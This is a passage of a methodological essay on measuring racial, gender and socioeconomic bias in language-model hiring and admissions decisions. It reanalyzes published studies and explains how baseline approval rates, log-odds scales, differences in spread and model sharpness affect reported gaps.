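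The models showed little bias with the simple prompt, but with the added details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points when averaged over the four instructions, favoring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks conclude that simple tests can make a biased model look fair. But the four open-weight models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants in the simple test, which left little room for a percentage-point gap. The lower approval rates with the added details might therefore have revealed a preference that also existed in the simple test.

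### A gap that the baseline does not explain

For Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight model, the baseline approval rate explains very little of the change in the racial gap. With the neutrality statement and the simple prompt, the model accepted 86.7% of white applicants and 87.2% of Black applicants. When the prompt included Meta's details, it accepted 50.9% and 62.4%. The gap in favor of Black applicants grew from 0.5 to 11.5 percentage points.

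Some growth in the approval gap was expected because the baseline moved to the steepest part of the logistic curve. But the original log-odds gap of 0.04 would give a gap of only about 1 percentage point at a baseline of 50.9%. After the change, the log-odds gap was 0.47.

The other three instructions gave the same result. In the table, a plus sign means the model favored Black applicants. We calculated the log-odds gaps and the predictions.

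| Instruction | White / Black, simple prompt | White / Black, Meta's details | Log-odds gap | Predicted gap at the new baseline | Observed gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal reminder | 85.1% / 83.3% | 43.2% / 55.9% | −0.14 → +0.51 | −3.3 points | +12.6 points |
| Emphatic warning | 87.8% / 87.8% | 60.8% / 70.7% | 0 → +0.44 | 0 points | +9.9 points |
| Assumption check | 84.2% / 82.9% | 38.3% / 45.5% | −0.10 → +0.30 | −2.3 points | +7.2 points |
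| Neutrality statement | 86.7% / 87.2% | 50.9% / 62.4% | +0.04 → +0.47 | +1.0 points | +11.5 points |

With the legal reminder and the assumption check, Gemma-3 12B slightly favored white applicants before the change and clearly favored Black applicants after it, a reversal that a constant shift cannot produce.

The samples are small. For the neutrality statement with the simple prompt, the published rates correspond to 189 white and 190 Black acceptances out of 218 each, a difference of one applicant. With Meta's details, there were 111 and 136, a gap of 11.5 points. The precision of that gap depends on how many matched pairs received different decisions, which cannot be determined from the published rates. If every such pair favored the Black applicant, the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 16 points. If matching did not reduce the noise at all, it runs from 2 to 21 (our calculation, treating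 the pairs as independent). In both cases the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the similar results for the other instructions make the increase more convincing.

### Other models given the same details

Not all the models responded like Gemma-3 12B. The next table shows the rates and gaps averaged over the four instructions. Again, we calculated the predictions and log-odds gaps ourselves.

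| Model | Baseline | Gap with simple prompt | Predicted gap at the new baseline | Observed gap | Log-odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% → 79% | +0.5 points | +1.5 points | +2.1 points | 0.09 → 0.14 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% → 81% | +0.5 points | +1.1 points | +3.8 points | 0.07 → 0.28 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% → 48% | −0.7 points | −1.1 points | +10.3 points | −0.05 → 0.43 |
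| Mistral Small 24B | 86% → 34% | +1.9 points | +3.7 points | +11.6 points | 0.15 → 0.49 |

For Gemma-2 27B, the percentage-point gap more than quadrupled, but we would expect most of that increase from the lower baseline. The percentage points alone could wrongly suggest that Meta's details had made this model much more biased. The prediction is rough because the model's simple test was the closest to saturation and its initial gap came from only four extra acceptances across all four instructions.

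For the other three models, the observed gap was about three times the prediction or more. The commercial models showed a similar pattern. By our calculation, the average log-odds gap rose from 0.11 to 0.43 for Claude 4 Sonnet, from 0.03 to 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.07 to 0.27 for GPT-4o. Judging from the published rates, the runs with Meta's details appear to have included a few more résumés for the commercial models, so the comparison is not exact.

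It is unclear why the company details had this effect. Karvonen and Marks suspected the passages about diversity on Meta's careers page, but deleting those passages left gaps of similar size in the commercial models. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's demographics, and race and gender never appeared as factors in the model's written reasoning.

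### An instruction to be more selective

The selectivity instruction lowered approval rates further, and in one case the result fits a constant log-odds gap well. With Meta's details, written reasoning and the neutrality statement, GPT-4o accepted 71.6% of white applicants and 77.0% of Black applicants. Adding the selectivity instruction lowered these rates to 14.4% and 18.0%.

The disparity appears smaller in percentage points, where the gap fell from 5.4 to 3.6, but larger as an approval ratio, which fell from 0.93 to 0.80, the four-fifths threshold. The log-odds gap barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.27. If it had stayed at 0.28, the gap at the new baseline would have been 3.9 percentage points, close to the observed 3.6 (our calculation).

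The other instructions show that this close match is not typical of GPT-4o.

| Instruction | White / Black, without selectivity | White / Black, with selectivity | Percentage-point gap | Approval ratio | Log-odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal reminder | 80.6% / 83.3% | 25.2% / 31.1% | 2.7 → 5.9 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.18 → 0.29 |
| Emphatic warning | 74.3% / 78.4% | 24.8% / 27.5% | 4.1 → 2.7 | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.22 → 0.14 |
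| Assumption check | 85.1% / 88.3% | 6.3% / 12.6% | 3.2 → 6.3 | 0.96 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.76 |
| Neutrality statement | 71.6% / 77.0% | 14.4% / 18.0% | 5.4 → 3.6 | 0.93 → 0.80 | 0.28 → 0.27 |

The approval ratio got worse in all four rows, as it tends to when approvals become rarer. With the emphatic warning, it got worse even though the gap shrank in both percentage points and log-odds. A researcher who reported only ratios would conclude that selectivity increased GPT-4o's bias under every instruction, but the other two measures each show an increase under two instructions and a decrease under the other two.

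Averaged over the instructions, GPT-4o's gap with selectivity was 4.6 points, a little above the 3.4 predicted from the new baseline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap rose from 2.7 to 7.7 points, compared with a predicted 5.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap rose from 0.2 to 7.2 points, although the predicted gap was slightly below zero. Across all three models, the log-odds gap rose in nine of the 12 comparisons (our calculation). The selectivity instruction therefore usually widened the gap by more than the lower baseline would predict, but the size of this additional effect varied widely.

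The match for the neutrality statement could also be due to chance. GPT-4o accepted 32 white and 40 Black applicants out of 222 each. By our calculation, the 95% interval for the log-odds gap is about 0.1 to 0.45 if all eight changed decisions favored Black applicants, and wider if some decisions also changed in favor of white applicants. The true gap could therefore have shrunk or grown by more than half.

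Another reason for caution is that this row may contain a copying error. The table gives the same two rates for men and women as for white and Black applicants, and does the same for the assumption check. The figures could still be correct, because they coincide whenever a model accepts as many white women as Black men, and a few other rows in the published tables have the same coincidence.

### Changes that reduced the gap

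The same test applies to attempts to make a model fairer. Karvonen and Marks report that asking the commercial models for written reasoning eliminated the bias that Meta's details had caused. For GPT-4o, the average gap fell from 6.6 points to 3.8. But the baseline also rose from 56% to 78%, and the log-odds gap fell only from 0.27 to 0.24. The higher baseline alone predicts a fall to 4.2 points, so written reasoning seems to have made GPT-4o more lenient without making it much fairer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap, however, fell from 8.4 points to 0.2, well below the level of about 3 points that its higher baseline predicts (our calculation).

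Karvonen and Marks also edited the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. For race and for gender, they found the direction in which the average activations for two groups differed, then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction. This raised Gemma-3 12B's average baseline from 48% to 67%. If the log-odds gap had stayed the same, the higher baseline would have reduced the observed gap from 10.3 points to just under 9 (our calculation). The observed gap fell to 0.2 points, so the edit also reduced the model's response to race.

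Comparisons between anti-bias instructions have the same problem, because the instructions affect how many applicants a model accepts. In the test with General Motors' details and the selectivity instruction, Gemma-2 27B accepted 75% of white applicants with the emphatic warning and 37% with the assumption check. The gaps were 3.6 and 8.6 points, respectively. We calculate that the lower baseline alone would widen the first gap to 4.8 points, so the baseline explains about a quarter of the difference between the two gaps. The rest of the difference suggests that the assumption check worked less well than the warning, although the samples were again small.

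### Telling a model the acceptance rate

Researchers sometimes try to set the baseline by stating an acceptance rate in the prompt. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applicants. The models sometimes accepted or rejected everyone, so the researchers adjusted the stated rate until the answers varied.

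The models did not follow the stated rate closely, so studies that state a rate in the prompt still need to report the observed one. Gemma admitted about 55% of applicants when told that the university admitted only 1%. It admitted about 41% in a version that presented the profile as a list and gave the rate as 20%. Karvonen and Marks instructed models to accept roughly the top 10% of applicants. GPT-4o accepted between 6% and 31%, depending on the applicants' race and the anti-bias instruction, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted between 52% and 71%.

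Nguyen and Tan also looked for prompts on which the models treated races differently, because they wanted to study how the models represented race. The gaps are therefore not representative of how the models would behave on an ordinary prompt.

The average approval rate barely changed in one of their comparisons. When only a name suggested the applicant's race, Gemma admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. When the prompt stated the race instead, it admitted 19% of white applicants and 57% of Black applicants. The average over the four races in the study was about 55% in the first version and 54% in the second, and both prompts gave the acceptance rate as 1%. Because the gap changed direction, neither the baseline nor the choice of scale can explain the change.

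Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, varied selectivity on a much larger scale. They asked four open-weight models to admit or reject 30,000 fictional college applicants at 60 real American institutions. The institutions fell into three tiers, with acceptance rates below 15%, from 15% to 30%, and from 30% to 50%. The prompt gave either the tier's range or the institution's exact rate. The study examined socioeconomic background instead of race, and one of its main indicators was whether the applicant qualified for an application fee waiver, a sign of low income.

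Stating the exact rate lowered a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model's admission rate in the least selective tier from 74.2% to 33.3%. Across all tiers, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 2.25 (0.81 in log-odds) without the exact rate and by 4.15 (1.42 in log-odds) with it.

To express this roughly in percentage points, we can treat the two admission rates as baselines for applicants without a waiver. The waiver would then add 12 points before the change and 34 after it. If the odds ratio had stayed at 2.25, the lower baseline would have raised the gap to only 20 points (our calculation). In this example, a bit over a third of the increase comes from the baseline and the rest from a stronger preference.

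When given the exact rate, Mistral became slightly stricter, and its odds ratio for a fee waiver rose from 2.04 to 2.42. Qwen became slightly more lenient in the less selective tiers, and its odds ratio fell from 1.86 to 1.59. In all three models, the preference was stronger in the version with stricter admissions. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern does not fit a constant shift.

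Pooling strong and weak applicants should shrink these odds ratios less than the log-odds gaps we calculated from average acceptance rates, because Nghiem and colleagues estimated them with a regression that controls for academic performance and institution. But the regression assumes that a fee waiver has the same effect in every tier, so we can't use it to check whether the preference is stronger at the most selective colleges. That check would have tested the constant-shift model more directly.

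### Tests with almost no variation

A large change in the baseline approval rate can leave no demographic gap to measure. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone when given the selectivity instruction, so Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that comparison instead. They also wrote a looser instruction for Claude 4 Sonnet, telling it that the company could interview 20 of more than 200 applicants but leaving out the demand for the top 10%. The model then accepted 39% of candidates, and its interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female applicants.

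We calculate that a racial gap of that size corresponds to a shift of about 0.44 in log-odds. At a baseline approval rate of 1%, the same shift would produce a gap of about half a percentage point, or roughly one applicant in a sample of 222, so Claude 4 Sonnet could easily have looked unbiased on the stricter test.

A Llama 3.1 model also rejected almost every college applicant in the study by Nghiem and colleagues, who left it out of their main regression. When they asked for a short justification with each decision, its admission rates became plausible, and a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 2.10, close to the figures for Mistral and Qwen in the original test. Asking for justifications may have created this preference as well as revealed it, but the decisions without justifications gave no evidence that the model was neutral.

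Some fairness scores improve when a model fails in this way. Nguyen and Tan's score measures how much decisions on the same qualifications vary between races, from 0 (no variation) to 50. Gemma's score on university admissions fell from 13.5 to 0 when a sentence against affirmative action was added, because the model rejected everyone. LLaMA scored 0 after being told that it was very important to ignore demographics, because it accepted everyone. Nguyen and Tan report the change in the acceptance rate next to each score, which makes the problem easy to see.

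Other instructions gave worse scores that saturation cannot explain. Telling Gemma not to discriminate because it is "illegal and unethical" raised its score to 23.1, while its acceptance rate fell from 55% to 42%. A constant shift would have produced a slightly smaller gap at 42% than at 55%.

Saturation can also occur when the approval rate is close to 100%. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 620 résumés that suggested different ethnic and cultural backgrounds through details such as community work. Most of the models shortlisted every candidate. The résumés were versions of only 20 originals, each of which met all the mandatory requirements and 80–90% of the desirable ones, so there were no weak applications to reject.

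The models also scored the candidates from 0 to 100, and the average difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points. The scores are better evidence than the shortlisting, because they can vary even when every candidate passes. But the models gave all the candidates similar scores, so 0.13 points may matter more than it seems. Chen and Xiao say that their measures are too coarse to detect small effects.

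Forcing a model to choose between two candidates fixes the average selection rate at 50%. When Chen and Xiao did this, the models mostly picked whichever candidate came first, and the selection ratio relative to Anglo candidates was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs a tie, and the apparent disparity disappeared. A 50% baseline makes a test sensitive to race, but also just as sensitive to candidate order and other irrelevant details.

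A low approval rate is less of a problem in a large study. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models the same prompt and 24,024 pairs of job applications with white- or Black-associated names. Callback rates ranged from 13% to 91% across the models. For GPT-oss-120b, which had the lowest rate, the callback rate was 0.16 percentage points higher for Black-associated names (95% interval: 0.61 points higher to 0.27 points lower). At a 13% baseline, this interval rules out a pooled log-odds gap larger than about 0.05 in either direction (our calculation). A study with the same approval rate but only 222 pairs would have estimated the gap much less precisely.

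Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in this study in percentage points, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap was larger in log-odds because the models' baseline callback rates differed. Llama-3.1-8B favored Black-associated names by 3.01 points at a callback rate of 42%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favored white-associated names by 2.12 points at a callback rate of 91%. In log-odds, these gaps are about 0.12 and 0.26 (our calculation). Gao and colleagues also note that GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap exceeds the 1.6 points found in a field experiment with large American employers. Those employers called back a much smaller share of applicants, so the comparison in percentage points does not show that the model responded more strongly to race than the employers did.

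### Larger shifts or more borderline cases

When the observed gap is far from the prediction, as it was for Gemma-3 12B, we can reject the hypothesis that the log-odds gap between average approval rates stayed constant. It is harder to tell whether the shift on each résumé grew, because the log-odds gap is non-collapsible, meaning that the gap between averages can change even when the shift on each résumé does not.

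The published gap for Gemma-3 12B could have widened without any increase in the effect of the name on the log-odds. This could happen if the model gives each résumé a fixed answer and a Black-associated name always raises the log-odds by 0.5. With the simple prompt, the model might clearly accept 189 of the 218 white applicants, clearly reject 28, and leave one close enough to the cut-off for the name to matter. That would give the published rates of 86.7% for white applicants and 87.2% for Black applicants. Meta's details could then have made the model stricter and left 25 rejected applicants just below the cut-off, which would give the published rates of 50.9% and 62.4%.

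The results for the legal reminder and the assumption check count against this explanation, because the gap initially favored white applicants. But those gaps came from only four and three applicants, respectively, and could be due to chance or to the particular names. To settle the question, researchers would need the probability of a yes for each résumé, to check whether changing the name on the same résumé shifted that probability more once the prompt included Meta's details. These probabilities are easy to obtain for the four open-weight models.

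Even with those probabilities, the prompt could be a confound, because the researchers changed the baseline in all of these experiments by rewording it. The new wording could affect how the model responds to race as well as how strict it is. A cleaner test keeps the wording fixed and varies the applicants' qualifications, so that the baseline changes only because some cases are stronger.

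## When the two groups have different decision curves

Varying the applicants' qualifications also shows whether the two groups' decision curves have the same shape, as they do in the constant-shift model. If approval rises more slowly with qualifications for one group than for the other, the gap can reverse as qualifications increase, and a test at a single qualification level will miss this.

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised the problem in 1993 in a critique of *audit studies*, field experiments in which matched Black and white testers applied for real jobs. Heckman restates the argument in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998).

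### The Heckman and Siegelman criticism

An employer reading an application sees some qualifications and has to guess at others, such as reliability. Suppose employers interview anyone whose seen and unseen qualifications together pass a cut-off. Suppose also that researchers give applicants from two groups the same seen qualifications, and that employers believe the groups' unseen qualifications are equal on average. Heckman and Siegelman showed that the same cut-off can still produce different interview rates if employers believe that unseen qualifications vary more in one group.

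Suppose the unseen part follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation, or *spread*, of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. An applicant whose visible qualifications fall one unit short of the cut-off succeeds only if the unseen part is at least one unit above average, which happens 16% of the time in the first group and 31% in the second. An applicant one unit above the cut-off fails only if the unseen part is more than one unit below average, so the success rates are 84% and 69%. The table gives our calculation for five levels of visible qualifications, with a plus sign where the second group does better.

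| Visible qualifications, relative to the cut-off | Spread of 1 | Spread of 2 | Percentage-point gap | Approval ratio | Log-odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | +13.6 | 0.14 | +2.09 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | +15.0 | 0.51 | +0.86 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| +1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | −15.0 | 0.82 | −0.86 |
| +2 | 97.7% | 84.1% | −13.6 | 0.86 | −2.09 |

No single number describes this pattern on any of the three scales. In a study with equal numbers of applications at −1 and +1, the overall approval rate would be 50% for both groups, and the measured gap would be zero.

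The level of visible qualifications that researchers choose can also hide real discrimination or make it appear to run the other way. In an example from Heckman, employers use a cut-off of 0.25 for Black applicants and 0 for white applicants, and the spread is 1.5 for Black applicants and 1 for white applicants. If the researchers set the visible qualifications at −0.5, both groups have an interview rate of 31%, so the results don't reveal the higher cut-off. At −1 the employers seem to favor Black applicants, by 20% to 16%, and at +1 they seem to favor white applicants, by 84% to 69% (our calculation).

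Heckman argues that the disparities in the audit studies could come from the level the researchers chose, which they rarely reported. He also points out that the two testers in a pair got the same result in 75% to 87% of the audits in Chicago, Washington and Denver. But in most of those audits neither tester got the job, and a low offer rate makes equal treatment look common. In Washington, at least one tester got an offer in 100 of the 241 pairs. Only the white tester got an offer in 46 of those 100 pairs, and only the Black tester did in 14.

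Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, notes that it is hard to tell whether test applications are strong or weak compared with those employers usually receive. But the formal argument depends on which side of the cut-off they fall, and the baseline approval rate gives some indication of that. If the unseen part averages zero, a rate below 50% means the visible qualifications fall short of the cut-off. Callback rates in hiring experiments are often 10% to 30%, so the group with the larger spread should have the advantage there. Many tests of language models use strong cases with approval rates above 80%, where the same two curves would put that group at a disadvantage. A hiring experiment and a language model test could therefore find opposite gaps even if the employers and the model had identical decision curves.

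### Neumark's correction

Neumark proposes a way to separate a difference in spread from a penalty that applies to a group at every level. For an application with visible qualifications x, the approval probability is

p = Φ((x − c + γ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, c the cut-off, γ the penalty or bonus for the group, and σ its spread. For the reference group, γ is 0 and σ is 1. A study with applications at only one level gives one approval rate for the other group, which is not enough to determine both γ and σ.

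Researchers can solve this problem by varying the qualifications within the study. In the example with spreads of 1 and 2, suppose they test applications with qualifications of −1 and 0. The approval rates are 16% and 50% for the first group, and 31% and 50% for the second. These rates correspond to positions on a standard normal curve of −1 and 0 for the first group, and −0.5 and 0 for the second. The same improvement in qualifications raises the first group's position by 1 and the second's by 0.5, so the second group's spread must be twice as large. Multiplying the second group's positions by 2 gives −1 and 0, the same as the first group's, so there is no penalty.

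With real data, a *heteroskedastic probit* does this in one step. An ordinary probit regression fits a normal curve with the same spread for everyone, while the heteroskedastic version estimates a separate spread for each group.

The method assumes that each qualification adds the same amount to an applicant's perceived quality in both groups. Testing this requires more than one qualification. The ratio between the two groups' coefficients should then be the same for every qualification, because a difference in spread shrinks all of one group's coefficients by the same factor. If experience counts half as much for Black applicants but language skills count equally for both groups, the assumption fails. The test can't distinguish an employer who discounts everything on a Black applicant's résumé by half from one who believes that Black applicants' unseen qualities are twice as variable, because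 both produce the same data.

Mistaking a smaller benefit from a qualification for a wider spread can produce a false penalty. Suppose both groups have a spread of 1, the cut-off is 1, and a degree is worth 1 to a white applicant but 0.5 to a Black applicant. Without a degree, 16% of each group succeeds. With one, 50% of white applicants and 31% of Black applicants do. The correction would give a spread of 2 for Black applicants and a penalty of 1 at every level, although employers treat applicants without degrees identically (our calculation). Violating the assumption never produced a false penalty in Neumark's simulations, but the cut-off was zero in those simulations, and Neumark notes that the results are less clear-cut at other cut-offs.

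### What the reanalyses found

Neumark applied the method to an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent résumés with Black- and white-sounding names to American employers. The uncorrected gap in callbacks was 3 percentage points. The corrected estimates ranged from 5.4 to 8.6 points, so the original analysis may have understated the discrimination. The corrected estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 4 points, and they extrapolate from the slope of the curve, which overstates the drop when the callback rate starts as low as 10%. The estimated spread was 15% to 37% larger for Black applicants than for white applicants, but the difference was not statistically significant.

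*Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2019) reanalyzed ten studies that varied applicants' qualifications. The table shows seven of its 13 labor market estimates, in percentage points. A minus sign means fewer callbacks for the named group, and the last column is the ratio of that group's spread to the comparison group's.

| Group and country | Standard gap | Corrected gap (standard error) | Ratio of spreads |
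| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turkish names, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Middle Eastern names, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Gay men, Cyprus | −41.0 | −47.6 (2.9) | 1.59 |
| Malay applicants, compared with Chinese, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |
| Chinese names, Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
| Pakistani names, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Black-sounding names, United States | −3.0 | −7.0 (4.0) | 1.26 |

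All 13 standard estimates showed discrimination, but only six of the corrected ones did. Of the other seven, four changed sign and three stayed negative but lost statistical significance. The Pakistani estimate hardly changed, but its standard error rose from 0.9 points to 7.8. The correction therefore made that result less certain but gave no reason to think the discrimination was spurious.

The Malaysian result is the most extreme and the hardest to believe. A ratio of 0.11 means that qualifications moved Malay applicants' chances about nine times as much as Chinese applicants' chances, measured on the normal curve. Employers may have had very different beliefs about how much the two groups vary, or they may have read the same qualifications differently. The test of the assumption did not reject it (p = 0.94), but this is weak support because the test can miss violations.

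All seven estimates from the housing studies still showed discrimination after the correction. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords care mostly about ability to pay, which a rental application may convey well, leaving them less to guess. In the direct test, the ratio of spreads differed significantly from 1 in only three of the 20 labor and housing estimates.

Carlsson, Fumarco and Rooth (2013), in *Artifactual Evidence of Discrimination in Correspondence Studies?*, reanalyzed data from four Swedish experiments. The callback rate for applicants with Arabic names was 9.6 points lower in one dataset and 12.8 points lower in another. After the correction, the gaps were 8.8 and 9.0 points, so the original difference between the datasets may have come from the strength of the applications. A 2.6-point advantage for women fell to 0.1. The ratios of spreads were 0.96, 0.83 and 1.13, none significantly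 different from 1. The standard errors of the corrected gaps were 2.4 to 3.6 points, so the close match between 8.8 and 9.0 could be luck. The second dataset also varied only one measure of quality, so Carlsson and colleagues could not test the assumption there.

The reanalyses show that the criticism could matter in practice, but not how often it does. Most of these studies were designed to estimate an average gap, and estimating a difference in slope takes far more data.

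### What carries over to a language model

Researchers who study employers see only a yes or no and have to infer the decision curve. With a language model, they can often read the approval probability at each credit score and plot a curve for each group, without assuming a normal distribution.

The curves can still have different slopes. When the applicant is Black, a language model might give less weight to a degree, or to everything in the application. The model's probabilities can show whether it gives less weight to all qualifications or only some, which would help anyone trying to correct the problem. Probabilities alone can't show whether the model has anything like an employer's belief about unseen qualities.

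Neumark argues that gaps caused by a difference in spread are an artifact of the experiment, partly because he knows of no legal writing that treats them as discrimination. Neumark and Rich add that these gaps would disappear if the test applications matched the range that employers receive. By our calculation, that is true only if real applicants are centered on the cut-off. If their visible qualifications average one unit below it, with a spread of 1, the groups in our first example would have approval rates of 24% and 33%. The effect on a particular applicant is also real at any level of qualification. If changing the stated race lowers a strong applicant's chance from 84% to 69%, the model has treated that person differently because of race, even if it would favor the same group among weak applicants.

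The original criticism applies most fully when researchers have only yes/no answers pooled over many applications. Suppose they vary credit scores across applications that differ in income and debt, and the model always gives the same answer to the same application. If it puts more weight on income and debt for women, the strength of women's applications will vary more at any given credit score. Women's approval rate will then rise more slowly with credit score, even if the model gives credit scores the same weight for everyone. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the model's approval probability for each application.

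### Testing for a difference in slope

An interaction term between group and qualification tests for different slopes:

log-odds of yes = a + b × q + d × g + k × q × g

Here q is the qualification level, and g is 0 for the reference profile and 1 for the other group. The slope is b for the reference profile and b + k for the other group, and the log-odds gap between them is d + k × q. If k is 0, the log-odds gap is d at every qualification level.

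Suppose a = 0, b = 1, d = 0.3 and k = −0.2. A weak application with q = −2 has an approval probability of 12% for the reference profile and 21% for the other group. At q = +2, the probabilities are 88% and 87%. The curves cross at q = 1.5. On its own, d means little because it is only the gap at q = 0, and the researcher chooses which application counts as zero.

A qualification that the researchers set, such as credit score, is a safer choice for q than the model's own log-odds for the reference profile, because random noise in those log-odds also enters the measured gap with the opposite sign. If an application happens to score too high for the reference profile, it seems to have both a stronger case and a smaller gap in the other group's favor. This would make k look negative even if the slopes were equal.

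Few published tests of language models check for such interactions. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) did so for a model that scored freelancers, and found that the weight of characteristics such as experience varied systematically with gender, ethnic origin and education. These differences were smaller than the main effects of the professional characteristics, which explained 90% of the variation in scores. The study describes the evaluation criteria as "fundamentally different" between groups, which seems too strong for effects of that size. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested hiring decisions by a range of open-weight models. Its regression with interactions between race, gender and age still gives each qualification the same weight for every group.

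A striking result for one combination of traits doesn't by itself establish an interaction. According to the title of Chupilkin's study, white men without degrees receive the lowest ratings. If being white, being male and lacking a degree each lowered the rating by a fixed amount, this group would come last without any interaction.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

A qualification can seem to help one group less even when the model gives it the same weight for everyone, because equal shifts in log-odds can produce unequal changes in percentage points. Suppose a degree adds 1.0 to everyone's log-odds of approval, and the model favors one group by 1.0 in log-odds. If the reference profile has a 50% chance without a degree, the favored group has a 73% chance. The degree then adds 23 points for the reference profile but only 15 for the favored group.

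With weaker applications, the pattern reverses. If the degree raises the reference profile's chance of approval from 1.8% to 4.7%, it raises the favored group's from 4.7% to 11.9%, so it now seems to help the favored group more. An analysis in percentage points can also miss an interaction that exists in log-odds. If one group's approval rate rises from 50% to 60% and the other's from 80% to 90%, both gain 10 percentage points, but the log-odds rise by 0.41 for the first group and 0.81 for the second.

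Cook and Kazinnik plotted two curves for a small Mistral model, and the curves converged at higher credit scores. This may have happened because their slopes really differed, or only because both curves came close to the upper limit of the confidence scale.

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, résumé quality and name interact on both the probability and log-odds scales, at least in the published rates. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names and from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names. The gap grew from 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points, but we would expect it to grow only to 2.9 if the log-odds gap were constant. Better résumés raised the log-odds of a callback by 0.26 for white-sounding names and 0.08 for Black-sounding names (our calculation).

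The difference of 0.18 between those two effects has a 95% interval of roughly −0.24 to +0.61, assuming about 1,200 independent applications in each of the four categories. Nearly 4,800 résumés were therefore too few to establish a difference in slope. Tests of language models can be much larger; Gao and colleagues gave each model 24,024 pairs. With that many pairs, and approval rates of 30% for the weaker half and 70% for the stronger half, the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.08, even without the extra precision from matching (our calculation).

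If the two curves don't cross, switching scales may remove the interaction. A scale other than percentage points or log-odds would make the two gains equal for the four callback rates above. Testing more levels of qualification makes this less likely to work, because the same scale has to work for all of them. If the curves cross on one scale, as they do with spreads of 1 and 2, they cross on every scale, and researchers have to report the gap separately for weak and strong applications.

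## Comparing models that differ in sharpness

Decision curves can differ in steepness between language models as well as between groups of applicants. A model's *sharpness* is how steeply its log-odds of approval rise with the strength of the case. A sharper model responds more strongly to every detail of an application, which can include the applicant's race. Two models can therefore have different log-odds gaps while giving race the same weight relative to credit score, or equal gaps while giving race very different relative weights.

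### Changing the temperature

The simplest way to make a model sharper is to lower its temperature. Before the model draws a token, the software divides every token's raw score by the temperature T. The log-odds of approval are the difference between two of these scores, so dividing the scores by T also divides the log-odds, and any gap in log-odds between groups, by T.

Suppose a model's log-odds of approval at a temperature of 1 are 2.0 for a white applicant and 1.5 for a Black applicant with the same application. The table gives our calculation for three temperatures.

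| Temperature | White applicant | Black applicant | Percentage-point gap | Log-odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 73.1% | 67.9% | −5.2 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 81.8% | −6.3 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 95.3% | −2.9 | −1.0 |

The log-odds gap doubles each time the temperature halves. The percentage-point gap grows at first but then shrinks, because the lowest temperature pushes both rates towards 100%. Yes is the more likely answer for both applicants at all three temperatures, so a system that always picks the more likely answer would approve both.

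Researchers can correct for a known sampling temperature. Yang and colleagues sampled answers at 0.7 in a medical experiment, which multiplies the log-odds by 1.43 compared with a temperature of 1. Differences in sharpness that come from training are harder to correct for because nobody publishes a number for them.

### How training changes a model's confidence

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) turned records from a US census survey into prompts and asked 17 models questions such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They calculated the probability of each answer from the model's token probabilities. Because the survey records each person's income, they could check *calibration*, meaning whether, for example, about 70% of the people given a 70% probability of earning that much actually do.

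Base models, which have only learned to predict text, gave probabilities too close to the middle. Models trained to follow instructions gave probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, however uncertain the outcome was. Asking these models to state a probability as a number instead of choosing an answer substantially improved calibration but slightly reduced predictive power. A model's apparent confidence depends on the question format as well as on training.

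These results mean that a log-odds gap could grow after instruction training even if the model ranked every applicant exactly as before. But they come from old models and concern predictions rather than approvals. Instruction training may also change which details a model responds to, so we can't treat it as a simple change of temperature.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues illustrates how much sharpness can matter. They showed two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. At a baseline of 50%, that shift would lower the probability by 12 percentage points. But the log-odds varied so much between biographies, with a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, that the shift rarely changed the answer. For the larger model, the gender swap changed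 the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

Dividing the shift by that standard deviation gives about 0.03, a ratio that would stay the same at any temperature. But the standard deviation also depends on the cases. Most biographies make it obvious whether someone is a nurse or a professor, so the log-odds would be far apart even for a model of ordinary sharpness.

### The warning about logit coefficients

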